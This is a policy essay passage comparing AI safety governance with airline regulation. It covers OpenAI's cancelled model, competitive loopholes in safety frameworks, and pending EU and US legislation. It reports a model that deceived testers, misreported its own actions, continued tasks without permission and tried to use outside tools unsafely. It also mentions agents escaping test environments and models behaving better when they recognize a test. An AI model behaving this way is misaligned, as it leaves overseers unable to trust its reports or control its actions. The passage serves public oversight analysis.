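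Then in September OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026), which summarizes reporting by The Wall Street Journal, describes two main problems. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

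This is the best evidence for the optimist. OpenAI, a leading developer, gave up a launch weeks before it was due because its own staff had found faults, and it did so before the model had hurt any customers. But it lost fairly little by doing this. It had released three other models that month, and by November it was selling another version of Astra, GPT-6.2. Customers would probably have disliked the faults too, so OpenAI likely had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to give up the launch.

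OpenAI also set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision. Outsiders hear about the models a developer cancels but may never hear about those it should have canceled. The closest airline comparison is a company like Alaska Airlines before an accident, when outsiders could not have told from its public record that it was lengthening its maintenance intervals too far.

### A promise that depends on rivals

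OpenAI's written safety rules allow for competitive pressure. In April 2025 it added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for severe risks, that lets it change its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system with weaker protections (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to disclose the adjustment publicly, and to keep its protections stronger than the rival's.

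The argument for the clause is reasonable. If a careless company already offers a dangerous capability, a careful one that withholds it may lose business without making anyone safer. But suppose two developers have the same clause and each rates its safeguards at 10. If one slips to 7, the clause lets the other drop to 8, which is still more protective. If the first slips again, the second can follow, and the clause itself sets no lower limit.

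An airline under Part 121 that discovers a rival is skipping inspections still has to do its own, and it can report the rival to the FAA. A binding minimum lets careful companies know how far a careless one can legally undercut them, which is perhaps its most useful effect in a competitive industry.

The framework has changed since. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI called the original, written mostly in 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own. In a policy statement the next month, OpenAI offered to develop voluntary standards with other leading developers, with or without government support. It also backed international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. OpenAI is asking for limits that would also apply to its rivals, presumably because it doubts that it can hold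 back alone for long.

### The rules that exist and the rules Congress is considering

When the US government's AI Safety Institute was new, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, observed in *What Boeing's Negligence Reveals About Corporate Incentives* that AI safety, unlike aviation safety, "is not legislated". That has become less true. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. The company also has its own Preparedness Framework, which in places goes beyond what the law requires.

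That gap between what the law requires and what the company does resembles the safety margin that Nance thought airlines were using up. OpenAI can reduce its voluntary safety practices at any time. If the law required more of them, OpenAI would have fewer it could cut under competitive pressure.

The European Commission has gained some of the powers of a safety regulator. The Next Web reported that since August 2, 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the European Union and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Union can influence companies based elsewhere by controlling access to its large market, as it did when it banned Indonesian airlines. In December Reuters relayed a report that the Commission would soon open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the escaped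 agents. Some lawyers think the law exempts such testing as research. If so, the Commission may have no authority over the stage at which the break-ins occurred.

A draft US bill of June 2026 would have written CAISI, the government's existing AI evaluation center, into law, according to DLA Piper (2026). It would also have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. In July some of its supporters introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Trahan, one of them spoke about an AI system that had broken out of its developer's test environment that same week.

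By December there were three main proposals, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in ways that an airline inspector would recognize:

- The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would have to judge models without a Part 121 to judge them by.
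- The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, which is the nearest to an FAA certificate.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended harm to third parties. Most of it would take 18 months to start.

Liability to third parties would deal with the problem that outsiders cannot take their business elsewhere, and it would give developers a reason to buy insurance. The 18-month wait before most of the law applies is a weakness, because a developer that released a version every month would put out 18 in that time.

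The choice of the Commerce Department may repeat a problem that Mary Schiavo complained about at the FAA, which once had a duty to promote aviation. Part of the department's work is to promote American business. None of the bills provides an obvious equivalent of the NTSB, whose independence lets it blame the regulator as readily as the company.

### Airline findings that researchers could test on AI

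Economists could ask whether a developer's finances affect its safety effort, as Rose did for airlines, but they would have very few companies to study. Rose had 726 airline-years and still fell just short of statistical significance. Six developers followed for five years make 30 developer-years. If everything else were equal, the margin of error would be about five times as large:

√(726 / 30) ≈ 4.9

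Researchers could then detect an effect only if it were more than five times the size of Rose's. Madsen's idea, that companies take the most risks when they are close to a target, may be easier to test. Researchers could check whether models get fewer days of testing before a rival's launch or a sale of shares, but developers would have to publish the dates. Spending on safety would be harder to compare, because work that makes a model more honest also makes it a better product, and each company can decide whether to count that work as safety spending.

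AI researchers can compare newcomers with other developers by giving every developer's model the same test thousands of times, which nobody studying airlines could do. A 10 percent difference in airline accidents would take decades to detect. If models fail a test 5 percent of the time, detecting the same relative difference takes about 33,000 runs for each group, which requires only computing time. Real AI incidents are much too scarce to reveal a difference that small. Detecting even a doubling from one period to the next would take about 24 incidents in the first period, and OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October 2026.

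Test results are only a substitute for what happens in use, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual. Researchers would also have to decide which companies count as new. Moving Air Florida between the new and established groups changed the result for airlines, and AI companies may be hard to classify too, because many young ones have founders who learned the work at older ones.

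Evaluator staffing is the easiest of the three to check and the most useful for Congress to ask about. The FAA's trouble after 1978 began when the number of airlines grew but the number of inspectors did not. The equivalent figures for AI would be the number of qualified evaluators per model released, the share of planned tests left unfinished, and how often developers released models before evaluators were done. An AI law could require a yearly staffing report like the one in Section 107 of the 1978 Act, along with the regulator's actual headcount.
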